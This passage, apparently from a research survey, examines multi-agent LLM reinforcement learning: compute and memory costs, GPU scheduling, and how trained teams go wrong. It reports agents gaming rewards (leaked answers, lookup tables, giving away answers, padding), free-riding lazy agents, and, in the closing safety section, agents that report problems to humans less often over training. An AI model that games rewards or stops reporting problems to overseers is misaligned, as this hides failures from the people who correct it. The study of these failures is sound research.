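The program swaps suggest that only a small part of the gain from JoMoHa's additions came from training a better Solver. Without a harness, the Solver from the full method scored 91.5%, 2 points more than the Solver that trained alone. The trained Engineer's program added another 5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the Engineer too, which helped only once the additions had made joint training work. A more direct test would train the Solver with the improved critics while keeping the Engineer frozen.

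Better credit assignment may matter more in larger teams, where random variation in the other agents' behavior adds more noise to a shared reward. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* compares the shared reward with an estimate based on removing an agent. For one role, the removal estimate had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three and 9% as much in a team of nine. With three agents, a credit signal designed to reduce noise did not improve training. With nine agents, six of them learning, the paper's less noisy signal raised test accuracy by 5.5 points more than the shared reward did, when each used its own best learning rate. The interval for this difference runs from 0.1 to 20.0 points, so the benefit could be negligible or very large.

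## What joint training costs in compute and engineering

Most of the compute in joint training goes to running the team, which is also necessary when training only a controller or some of the agents. The total depends on the tokens and tool calls in each rollout, the number of rollouts per task, the memory each trained model needs, and the time GPUs are idle while slow agents finish.

### The price of a rollout

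For a team in which an orchestrator creates $K$ subagents, Zhang estimates the cost of one rollout as

$$C_{\text{rollout}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(L_i\,c_{\text{tok}}+T_i\,c_{\text{tool}}\big)+C_{\text{orch}}.$$

Subagent $i$ reads and writes $L_i$ tokens and makes $T_i$ tool calls. A token costs $c_{\text{tok}}$ and a tool call costs $c_{\text{tool}}$, in the same unit, such as dollars. $C_{\text{orch}}$ is the orchestrator's cost, which depends on the number of subagents and the length of the run. In a fixed workflow without an orchestrator, $C_{\text{orch}}$ is zero and the sum can run over the agents' calls.

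In the running example, the planner, solver and checker make five calls when the checker catches the solver's mistake. If each call uses 5,000 tokens and no tools, the rollout uses 25,000 tokens, and a GRPO group of eight such rollouts uses 200,000. A single model that answers in one 5,000-token call uses 40,000 tokens for its eight rollouts. With 64 problems per training step, the team uses 12.8 million tokens per step and the single model uses 2.56 million.

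Reading can add a lot to this. If each call writes 5,000 tokens and also reads everything written before it, the five calls read 0, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens, or 50,000 in all, twice as many as they write. Reading takes less time per token than writing, because a model can process a whole prompt at once, but the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. Passing on less text reduces it. In *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models send one another only their final answers.

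A large swarm uses far more compute. Kimi K2.6 can take up to 4,000 steps per task, including those of its subagents. If we assume 1,000 tokens per step, one rollout would use 4 million tokens and a group of eight would use 32 million, 160 times as many as in the example. However, the 4,000-step limit is for the finished product, and Moonshot has not said that its training rollouts are that long. According to Zhang, most academic experiments use 10 to 100 steps.

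Measured differences between teams and single agents can be smaller than the fivefold difference in the example. Zhao and colleagues timed their training on four H100 GPUs:

| Task and system | Rollouts, minutes per iteration | Updates, minutes per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, single agent | 4 | 1 |
| Programming, team of two | 8 | 2 |
| Games, single agent | 2.8 | similar to programming |
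| Games, team of two | 1.5 | similar to programming |

In games, the team's rollouts took about half as long as the single agent's because the team often solved the puzzle early, while the single agent kept trying until it ran out of turns.

### What freezing agents saves

Freezing an agent removes its outputs from the update, but the agent still has to write them. For eight five-call rollouts of the example, the numbers of tokens written are:

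| What learns | Agents' tokens generated | Agents' tokens used in updates |
|---|---|---|
| External controller | 200,000 | 0 |
| Solver only | 200,000 | 80,000 |
| All three agents | 200,000 | 200,000 |

If the controller is a language model, its own tokens come on top.

Generating text usually takes longer than learning from it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. In the programming team, rollouts took 8 of every 10 minutes, so faster updates could save at most 20% of the total time. Leaving out 60% of the tokens in the updates would save 12%, if update time is proportional to the number of tokens.

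Freezing agents can reduce the compute needed for rollouts in other ways. MLPO runs its frozen agents less often by storing and reusing their first-round solutions, and Moonshot began training its main agent with smaller subagents. If the frozen agents are closed models, developers need no memory for them but pay for every token.

### Three models or three adapters

Freezing a model saves much more memory than time. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam uses to scale the updates. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 GB to train, while a frozen copy takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB.

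LoRA adapters need far less. Rank-64 adapters for all the main weight matrices of a typical 7-billion-parameter model have about 160 million parameters, which take 2.6 GB to train. For a team of three, the totals are:

| Setup | Frozen weights | Trained parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models, all fully trained | 0 GB | 336 GB | 336 GB |
| One fully trained model, with one frozen copy for the other two agents | 14 GB | 112 GB | 126 GB |
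| One fully trained model shared by all agents | 0 GB | 112 GB | 112 GB |
| Three LoRA adapters on one frozen base | 14 GB | 8 GB | 22 GB |

Training three adapters takes about a fifteenth of the memory of fully training three models. It also takes much less than fully training one agent and freezing the other two, so limited memory is not a strong reason to freeze agents if adapters work well enough for the task. These figures exclude the memory for processing text, which depends on the text's length and how many rollouts run at once, and any extra copies of the weights used for generation.

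Adapters do little to reduce the cost of rollouts. Every token still passes through the full base model, whichever adapter is active.

### Separate or shared GPUs

Most software for training language models with RL is built to train a single policy with one set of GPUs and one collection of training data. Zhao and colleagues extend this by giving every model its own pool of GPUs. In each pool, one process generates outputs and another updates the model's weights. CPUs run the programs and puzzles, and a router sends each agent's outputs to the pool that trains its model.

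Separate pools let several models update at the same time, but some pools may be underused. In the five-call example, the solver and checker make two calls each and the planner makes one. If the three pools are equal and all calls take equally long, the planner's pool is idle at least half the time, even when the system runs many rollouts at once.

MARTI, a framework by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, also trains the agents separately. It runs the conversations and assigns the rewards centrally, then sends each agent's outputs to that agent's own trainer. In the experiments, each agent had its own machine with eight A800 GPUs, so three agents needed 24 GPUs.

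Feng and colleagues instead put all the models in one pool. The system loads an agent's model onto the GPUs when the agent has to act, and frees that memory for another model when the agent is idle. Isolated policies then need no more GPUs than a shared one, although switching between models takes time. The GPU hours below are the number of GPUs multiplied by the estimated training time.

| Team | GPUs | Shared policy, GPU hours | Isolated policies, GPU hours | Increase |
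|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, three agents, 3B | 4 | 48 | 52 | 8% |
| Search, three agents, 7B | 8 | 200 | 208 | 4% |
| Maths, two agents, 4B | 4 | 140 | 152 | 9% |
| Maths, two agents, 8B | 8 | 296 | 336 | 14% |

The increases are small because isolating the policies doesn't require generating more text. The same agents make the same kinds of calls, and the system only divides their outputs among more models. Using smaller models changes GPU hours more. A search team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and two 3-billion-parameter agents took 128 GPU hours, 38% fewer than three isolated 7-billion-parameter models. Feng and colleagues don't give GPU hours for their single-agent baselines, so these figures don't show how much more compute a team needs than one model.

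### Waiting for the slowest agent

Zhang's formula adds up the work of all agents, but when agents run in parallel, the elapsed time depends on the slowest. If three solvers take 20, 40 and 100 seconds, an aggregator can't start until 100 seconds have passed. GPUs reserved for the two faster solvers would be idle for 140 of their combined 200 seconds.

Other rollouts can fill these gaps. Zhao and colleagues' trainer submits each agent's call as a separate request and starts a new one whenever another finishes. Memory limits how many requests can run at once. Suppose the GPUs can hold 256 texts at a time and training runs 32 tasks with four alternatives each. Each agent then needs room for 128 texts, so only two agents can work at the same time.

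Zhang, Tian and colleagues measured how much time asynchronous generation saves over synchronous generation. The synchronous version generates outputs in fixed batches, while the asynchronous one lets up to 64 conversations proceed independently.

| Rounds of interaction | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 917 s | 888 s | 3% |
| 5 | 2,194 s | 2,023 s | 8% |
| 8 | 3,308 s | 2,928 s | 11% |

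Longer conversations benefit more because they have more points at which a fast agent would otherwise wait. With only 32 conversations running at a time, the asynchronous version took 17% longer than the synchronous one for two rounds, probably because it left part of the GPUs' capacity unused. In a separate test, raising the limit from 128 to 512 conversations saved little further time.

Pipelining is another way to keep GPUs busy. Suppose the planner, solver and checker have separate GPUs, each takes ten seconds per problem, and each handles one problem at a time. Completing eight problems one after another takes 240 seconds. If the planner starts the next problem as soon as it passes on its plan, all eight take 100 seconds. According to Zhang, MarsRL uses this kind of pipeline to run different stages of different rollouts at the same time.

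Even with a perfect pipeline, the trainer may have to wait for the last rollout before it updates the weights. Agent Lightning avoids this by separating execution from training. One part of the system runs the agents and puts finished rollouts into a buffer, and the trainer takes them when it is ready. However, some rollouts may then come from slightly older weights. In a jointly trained team, those rollouts would also reflect how each agent's teammates used to behave, which makes it even harder to learn alongside changing teammates.

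The separation also has an engineering advantage. A deployed agent depends on its harness, which is the prompts, tools and control program around the model. Developers who rebuild a workflow inside a training system may change the prompts an agent receives or the actions it can take, and so train it for different conditions from those it will work in. Zhang found only one framework, Agent Lightning, that explicitly treats the harness as a fixed interface for training.

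### Linear in agents, quadratic in depth?

If every agent makes the same number of calls, doubling the number of agents doubles the calls per rollout. Zhao and colleagues state that update time grows by at most a factor of $NT$ over training a single agent, for $N$ agents and $T$ turns. For two programming agents with up to four turns, that limit is eight, well above the measured factor of two. By their own count of training outputs, the factor is $N$ when the single agent also takes $T$ turns, and $NT$ only when it answers once.

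A larger team may also need more rollouts to learn. According to the *Landscape* survey by Zhang and colleagues, the number needed is roughly proportional to the number of agents and to the square of the interaction depth, or number of turns. The survey gives no derivation, measurement or citation for this claim. If it is right, the increase in rollouts multiplies the increase in tokens per rollout, so doubling the number of agents would quadruple the total tokens, and doubling the number of turns would multiply them by at least eight.

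A rough calculation can produce the same pattern, but only under particular assumptions. Suppose $N$ agents share their weights and each writes one output in each of $H$ turns. REINFORCE with a baseline $b$ estimates the gradient from one rollout as

$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{j=1}^{NH}g_j,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the log-probability of output $j$. If these gradients are uncorrelated, similar in size and nearly independent of the reward, and $b$ is the mean reward, then the noise is approximately

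$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)\approx NH\,\overline{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,\operatorname{Var}(R).$$

If $R$ is the sum of independent rewards for each turn, its variance is proportional to $H$, and the noise grows in proportion to $NH^2$, as in the survey. But if the team gets a single score of 0 or 1 for its final answer, the variance of $R$ can't exceed 0.25, however many turns there are, and the noise grows only in proportion to $NH$. Isolated policies would change the result again, because each agent's gradient would include only its own $H$ outputs. Less noise doesn't always mean that fewer rollouts are enough, since tasks with more agents or turns may also be harder to learn.

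Theoretical work doesn't support one general rule either. Su and Wu's bound for dependent subtasks includes the square of the number of agents. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) studies agents that directly affect only their neighbours in a network. The complexity of its algorithm depends on how many agents lie within a chosen distance of one another. In a long chain with a distance of one, that number is at most three, so lengthening the chain doesn't increase it. If every agent affects every other, the complexity grows exponentially with the size of the team. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2023) proves that, under some conditions, having many agents need not require extra samples. Neither result concerns language models, but both suggest that a team's structure matters as well as its size.

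In MARTI's synchronous version, four times as many rounds took 3.6 times as long, so running time can grow almost linearly with depth. The timings don't measure how many rollouts the agents need to learn. Testing the survey's statement would require training teams of different sizes and depths on the same tasks until they reached the same score, then counting the rollouts.

### Gains at equal compute

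A fair test of joint training would give the single model as much compute as the team. In the running example, 200,000 tokens are enough for 40 attempts by the single model instead of eight. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of including a success, and a group of 40 has an 87% chance. Because GRPO gives no training signal when every attempt in a group fails, the extra attempts could help a lot on hard problems.

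More compute doesn't automatically help, however. When Zeng and colleagues gave one model three times as many samples and optimiser steps, its best score was lower than with ordinary training. For a fair comparison, the single model's training would therefore also have to be tuned for the larger budget.

Zhao and colleagues did not match training compute between the team and the single agent. On LiveCodeBench, their best 8-billion-parameter team scored 33.1%, compared with 25.7% for a single agent trained with GRPO, but each iteration took the team twice as long. They also trained a single agent to revise its own answer over several turns, and it scored 16.8%, so extra turns alone don't explain the team's lead. But they don't report matching the number of tokens, and revising an answer without new information may be a poor use of them. A longer first answer or a vote among several answers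 would have been a stronger comparison, since both worked well for the single models that Zeng and colleagues trained.

The comparison with single agents in *Dr. MAS* has a similar problem. Teams and single agents had the same number of rollouts per question, but a maths team's rollout could include two solver attempts and two verifier reviews. With isolated policies, the 4-billion-parameter maths team averaged 61.1%, against 55.9% for a single agent trained with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter search team had a smaller lead, 43.8% against 42.1%.

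Zhang, Tian and colleagues came closer by matching the number of answers each system could generate at test time. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of maths problems for two models of about 3 billion parameters. In the last three rows, every system generates four answers per problem.

| Trained system | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, one answer | 37.6 | 28.7 |
| Single agent, vote over four answers | 40.5 | 30.0 |
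| Team whose answers another agent combines | 43.1 | 31.0 |
| Debating team | 45.6 | 32.1 |

Before training, voting beat debate for both models, by 4.1 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. After training, debate beat voting by 5.1 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama. This is better evidence for joint training than a comparison between a whole team and a single answer. However, debaters read one another's answers, so debate and voting may still use different numbers of tokens.

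The debating team's lead also depended on adjusting each agent's reward for how its current answer compared with its earlier ones. Without this adjustment, the Qwen team scored 36.6%, below the single agent's vote. The systems could give the same number of answers at test time, but Zhang, Tian and colleagues don't report giving them equal compute during training, when each agent in a team had eight GPUs of its own.

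## How trained teams go wrong

A team's score can rise during training even when one of its agents contributes almost nothing. Suppose the planner in the running example works out the whole answer and the solver only repeats it. When the answer is right, both agents get the same positive advantage, so the solver becomes more likely to repeat the planner. The solver is *free-riding*, which means it benefits from a shared reward while leaving the work to another agent.

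### A planner and its idle partner

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner (the "meta-thinking agent") and a reasoning agent that carries out the planner's instructions. In the single-turn version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoning agent answers. The agents have separate weights, and training alternates between them. The reasoning agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one in the required format and −1 for a wrong one in any other format. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the answers that follow its plan, minus a penalty if the planner writes an answer in the required format. Across seven maths benchmarks, the single-turn version averaged 53.1% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50.5% for ordinary single-agent RL.

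In the multi-turn version, the agents alternate until the planner declares the problem finished. They share weights and learn at the same time, and every turn in a run gets the same advantage. Wan and colleagues report an average gain of about five points, but under some limits on length and number of turns, the agents began repeating themselves or sending empty replies.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, call this the lazy-agent problem. In one of their examples, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2!·2!) = 1,260.

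An agent's influence was measured by blocking the model's attention to one of its messages and comparing the probabilities for the next message with and without the block. A small KL divergence between them means the message made little difference. In untrained teams, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500 went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it, a drop of only three problems, so the influence measurements are stronger evidence of a problem. Instructions to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoning agent's original influence.

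*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* measures idling in a game where two agents cook soup in separate halves of a kitchen. After joint training, one agent chose to wait in 72% of its decisions, and neither ever passed the other an item. Each agent could make soup without the other, and they delivered four and two soups when tested alone. Together they averaged 6.8, so the idle agent probably still delivered some soups. In a second layout, neither agent could finish a soup without the other. A team trained there averaged 7.6 soups, and its agents delivered none when tested alone. Idling therefore seems to depend partly on whether one agent can do the task without the other.

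But an uneven division of work isn't always a fault. In Avalon-M1, the team with a CEO and up to eight specialists, Zarov and colleagues found that lead engineers made twice as many production tool calls as other specialists. The others spent 31% of their calls on coordination, compared with 6.5% for the leads.

### Why a blank reply can pay

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the lazy-agent problem to a term in ReMA's objective. It divides each run's loss by the number of turns $T$, so that long conversations don't dominate the update. If $Z_t$ is the gradient that turn $t$ would otherwise contribute, its actual contribution is

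$$g_t=\frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

Suppose a run lasts two turns if the reasoning agent sends a blank reply and four if it works on the problem. If both runs succeed and the two replies would otherwise have equal gradients, the blank reply gets a weight of 1/2 and the useful one 1/4, so training reinforces the blank reply twice as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns than the others.

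The argument is incomplete, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues add that when both runs fail, the shorter one is penalised less. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller $T$ makes a penalty larger too. Dividing by $T$ therefore favours blank replies after a good plan, when runs tend to beat the group's average, and discourages them after a bad plan. The net effect depends on how often each case occurs. Even without this division, the shared advantage gives the reasoning agent full credit for copying a correct planner.

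Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by $T$ and adds two rewards:

- **Influence.** The method deletes a message from the history and measures how much less likely the next message becomes. It averages this over messages with nearly the same meaning in other runs, so the score depends less on one wording or one continuation. The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward messages for having little influence, but this is presumably a misprint.
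- **Restarting.** The reasoning agent can discard its earlier work and begin again. It earns +1 if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if the effect is the reverse.

An agent can have a lot of influence without being useful, for example when the next agent copies its confident mistake. The reward for a correct final answer has to counteract this, and the two extra rewards each have a weight of only 0.1.

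The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model size | Untrained | ReMA | One agent trained with GRPO | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

ReMA did worse than a single trained agent at every model size, while Dr. MAMR did better. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA's reward dropped to zero after 150 steps, while Dr. MAMR's did not collapse. Dr. MAMR scored 52.3% on OlympiadBench with that model. Restoring the division by $T$ lowered this to 47.9%, and leaving out the influence reward lowered it to 45.3%, so both changes seem to help.

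The lead over single-agent training is less certain than it looks from the averages. At 14 billion parameters, more than half of the lead comes from six extra correct answers on the two smallest benchmarks. Dr. MAMR's models also had supervised training on examples of restarting. The ReMA baseline is also unclear, because four of its seven scores for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those Wan and colleagues published for the single-turn version.

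### Rewards that agents can earn without helping

Wan and colleagues also tested a reward for the planner based on consistency instead of correctness:

$$R_{\text{planner}}=\frac{\text{number of times the most common answer appears}}{\text{number of answers}}.$$

If four attempts at the running example give 33, 33, 33 and 66, the planner gets a reward of 0.75 although most of the answers are wrong. If the planner states an answer in its plan, all four attempts may agree, giving it a reward of 1. Planners trained with this reward often included the final answer. The penalty for giving answers away covered only the special answer format, so an answer in ordinary text could escape it. The agents largely swapped roles, with the reasoning agent checking the planner's solution. One typical checking phrase became 30 times as common as under the correctness reward.

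Wan and colleagues also used a format penalty when they trained a planner to choose whether to divide the problem into parts, rewrite it or add nothing. A 1-billion-parameter planner quickly settled on adding nothing, which they think it did to avoid formatting errors. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to adapt its choice to the difficulty of the problem.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to reduce laziness by having a separate model score every turn. Training collapsed after 30 steps, which they attribute to agents gaming the scores. But the paper's formula adds the score to the probability ratio in GRPO, not to the advantage. A score above the clipping margin could then block learning from successful turns while failed turns still changed the weights. This might cause a collapse even if no agent gamed the scores.

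Agents can also game rewards by padding their messages, though this is easier to explain than to quantify. When every token in a message gets the same advantage, rewarding a useful message also makes its padding more likely. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) instead gives credit for a useful statement only to the tokens that express it. Zarov and colleagues address extreme padding by excluding an agent's tokens from the update when the agent repeats the same short passage at least 20 times.

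A bonus for valid tool calls can similarly reward unnecessary searches. Zarov and colleagues penalise calls that are malformed or return errors, but give no bonus for successful ones. They also penalise teams for using fewer specialists than their budget allows. This second penalty makes the model practise working in a team, but it could encourage needless use of specialists, much like the spurious parallel work that Moonshot tried to prevent.

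A judge trained alongside the agents can drift with them. If it is rewarded for agreeing with the team, the judge and the agents may converge on the same wrong answers, raising scores without improving accuracy. Zhang lists judge drift among five ways teams can game their rewards. In a related change, the evaluators in Zeng and colleagues' generator-evaluator loop came to accept almost every finished wrong answer when the loop used the two larger models. This did limited harm because the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the correct one, not on the evaluator's verdict.

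Rewards from a fixed check can't drift with the agents. The remedies in Zhang's survey include checking proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Programs can similarly be run against tests. But agents can still exploit weaknesses in the tests or the environment. Zarov and colleagues had problems, including reward hacking, with nearly all the open training environments they used. The hacks they list include using leaked reference answers and lookup tables.

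### New partners, prompts and team sizes

Agents that train together may rely on habits that a new partner doesn't share. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to free-riding. In its model, agent $i$'s payoff is the shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort, $R-c_i$. If a two-agent team succeeds whenever at least one agent works, training can produce teams in which one agent always works and the other never does. Such a team does well, but two free-riders from different teams would fail if paired.

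Their remedy trains each agent to expect somewhat worse behaviour from its partners than it has seen so far. If $x_i$ is the agent's policy and $x_{-i}$ its partners' policies, the agent maximises

$$U_i^\tau=\inf_p\Big\{U_i(x_i,p)+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,x_{-i})\Big\},$$

where $U_i$ is the ordinary expected payoff, $p$ is an imagined change in the partners' behaviour, and $\tau$ sets how cautious the agent is. The KL term limits how far $p$ can move from the partners' actual behaviour.

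Suppose success is worth 1, working reduces an agent's payoff by 0.3, and the partner works 90% of the time. Free-riding then has an expected payoff of 0.9, and working has a payoff of 0.7. With $\tau=5$, the value of free-riding falls to about 0.45, while working is still worth 0.7 because it guarantees success. Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games of this type, if the agents are cautious enough, their efforts cannot differ by more than a chosen amount at any equilibrium.

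In the experiments, agents trained with ordinary independent PPO repeatedly learned to free-ride, while cautious agents worked more reliably with new partners. The evidence for language models is preliminary and small in scale. The theory also doesn't directly explain ReMA's lazy agent, because that agent's reward included no penalty for effort.

Earlier experiments with language models give only partial evidence about how trained agents work with new partners. SAT first made its replacement agents resemble the old ones, and AT-GRPO's swap test only exchanged roles among the existing agents. As for team size, the debaters that Park and colleagues trained in pairs still cooperated well in teams of three.

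Zhang, Li and colleagues changed the prompt of ReMA's trained reasoning agent to let it discard earlier work, without retraining either agent. Accuracy was equal or better on eight benchmarks, with gains of about eight points on AMC23 and OlympiadBench. The agents tolerated the new instructions, but these were designed to help, so this is a weak test of robustness to changed prompts.

Zarov and colleagues tested their trained model alone and with up to two, four or eight hired specialists. The table shows percentage scores on professional tasks (JobBench), mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) and two programming benchmarks.

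| Benchmark | Alone | 2 hires | 4 hires | 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 (Hard) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |

Larger teams helped most when they could divide the work. The largest team did worst on the programming benchmarks, but it solved only about six fewer tasks on each than the best-scoring team, assuming the benchmarks had 89 and 51 tasks, which is consistent with the scores. Training had included teams of up to eight specialists, so these results don't show how the model would perform in larger teams than those used in training.

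### Readability and safety

Zarov and colleagues also report that their agents' private reasoning became more concise and telegraphic during RL. Messages between agents could still be easy to read. At step 112 of 200, for example, an agent acting as lead engineer reported in ordinary sentences that a chess program passed 1,150 of 1,270 tests, and named the teammates working on the remaining failures. Neither observation measures how well people can understand the messages, and one clear report may not be typical.

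Agents from checkpoints throughout training were put through three safety scenarios: an opportunity to take control from humans, a cyberattack, and a request to sign a falsified safety report. No agent took control or joined the attack, and at every checkpoint at least 99% of the engineer agents refused to sign. But over training, agents became less likely to tell humans about the problem in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios. In the safety-report scenario, they told humans less often midway through training, but the rate then recovered.

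Zarov and colleagues call this pattern *organisational insularity*. The share of training runs in which agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%, so the pattern was not part of a general decline in checking. The researchers suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. Comparing checkpoints also can't show whether training the agents as a team was responsible, because RL on a single agent might have had the same effect. The researchers plan to test rewards for reporting problems to people outside the team.
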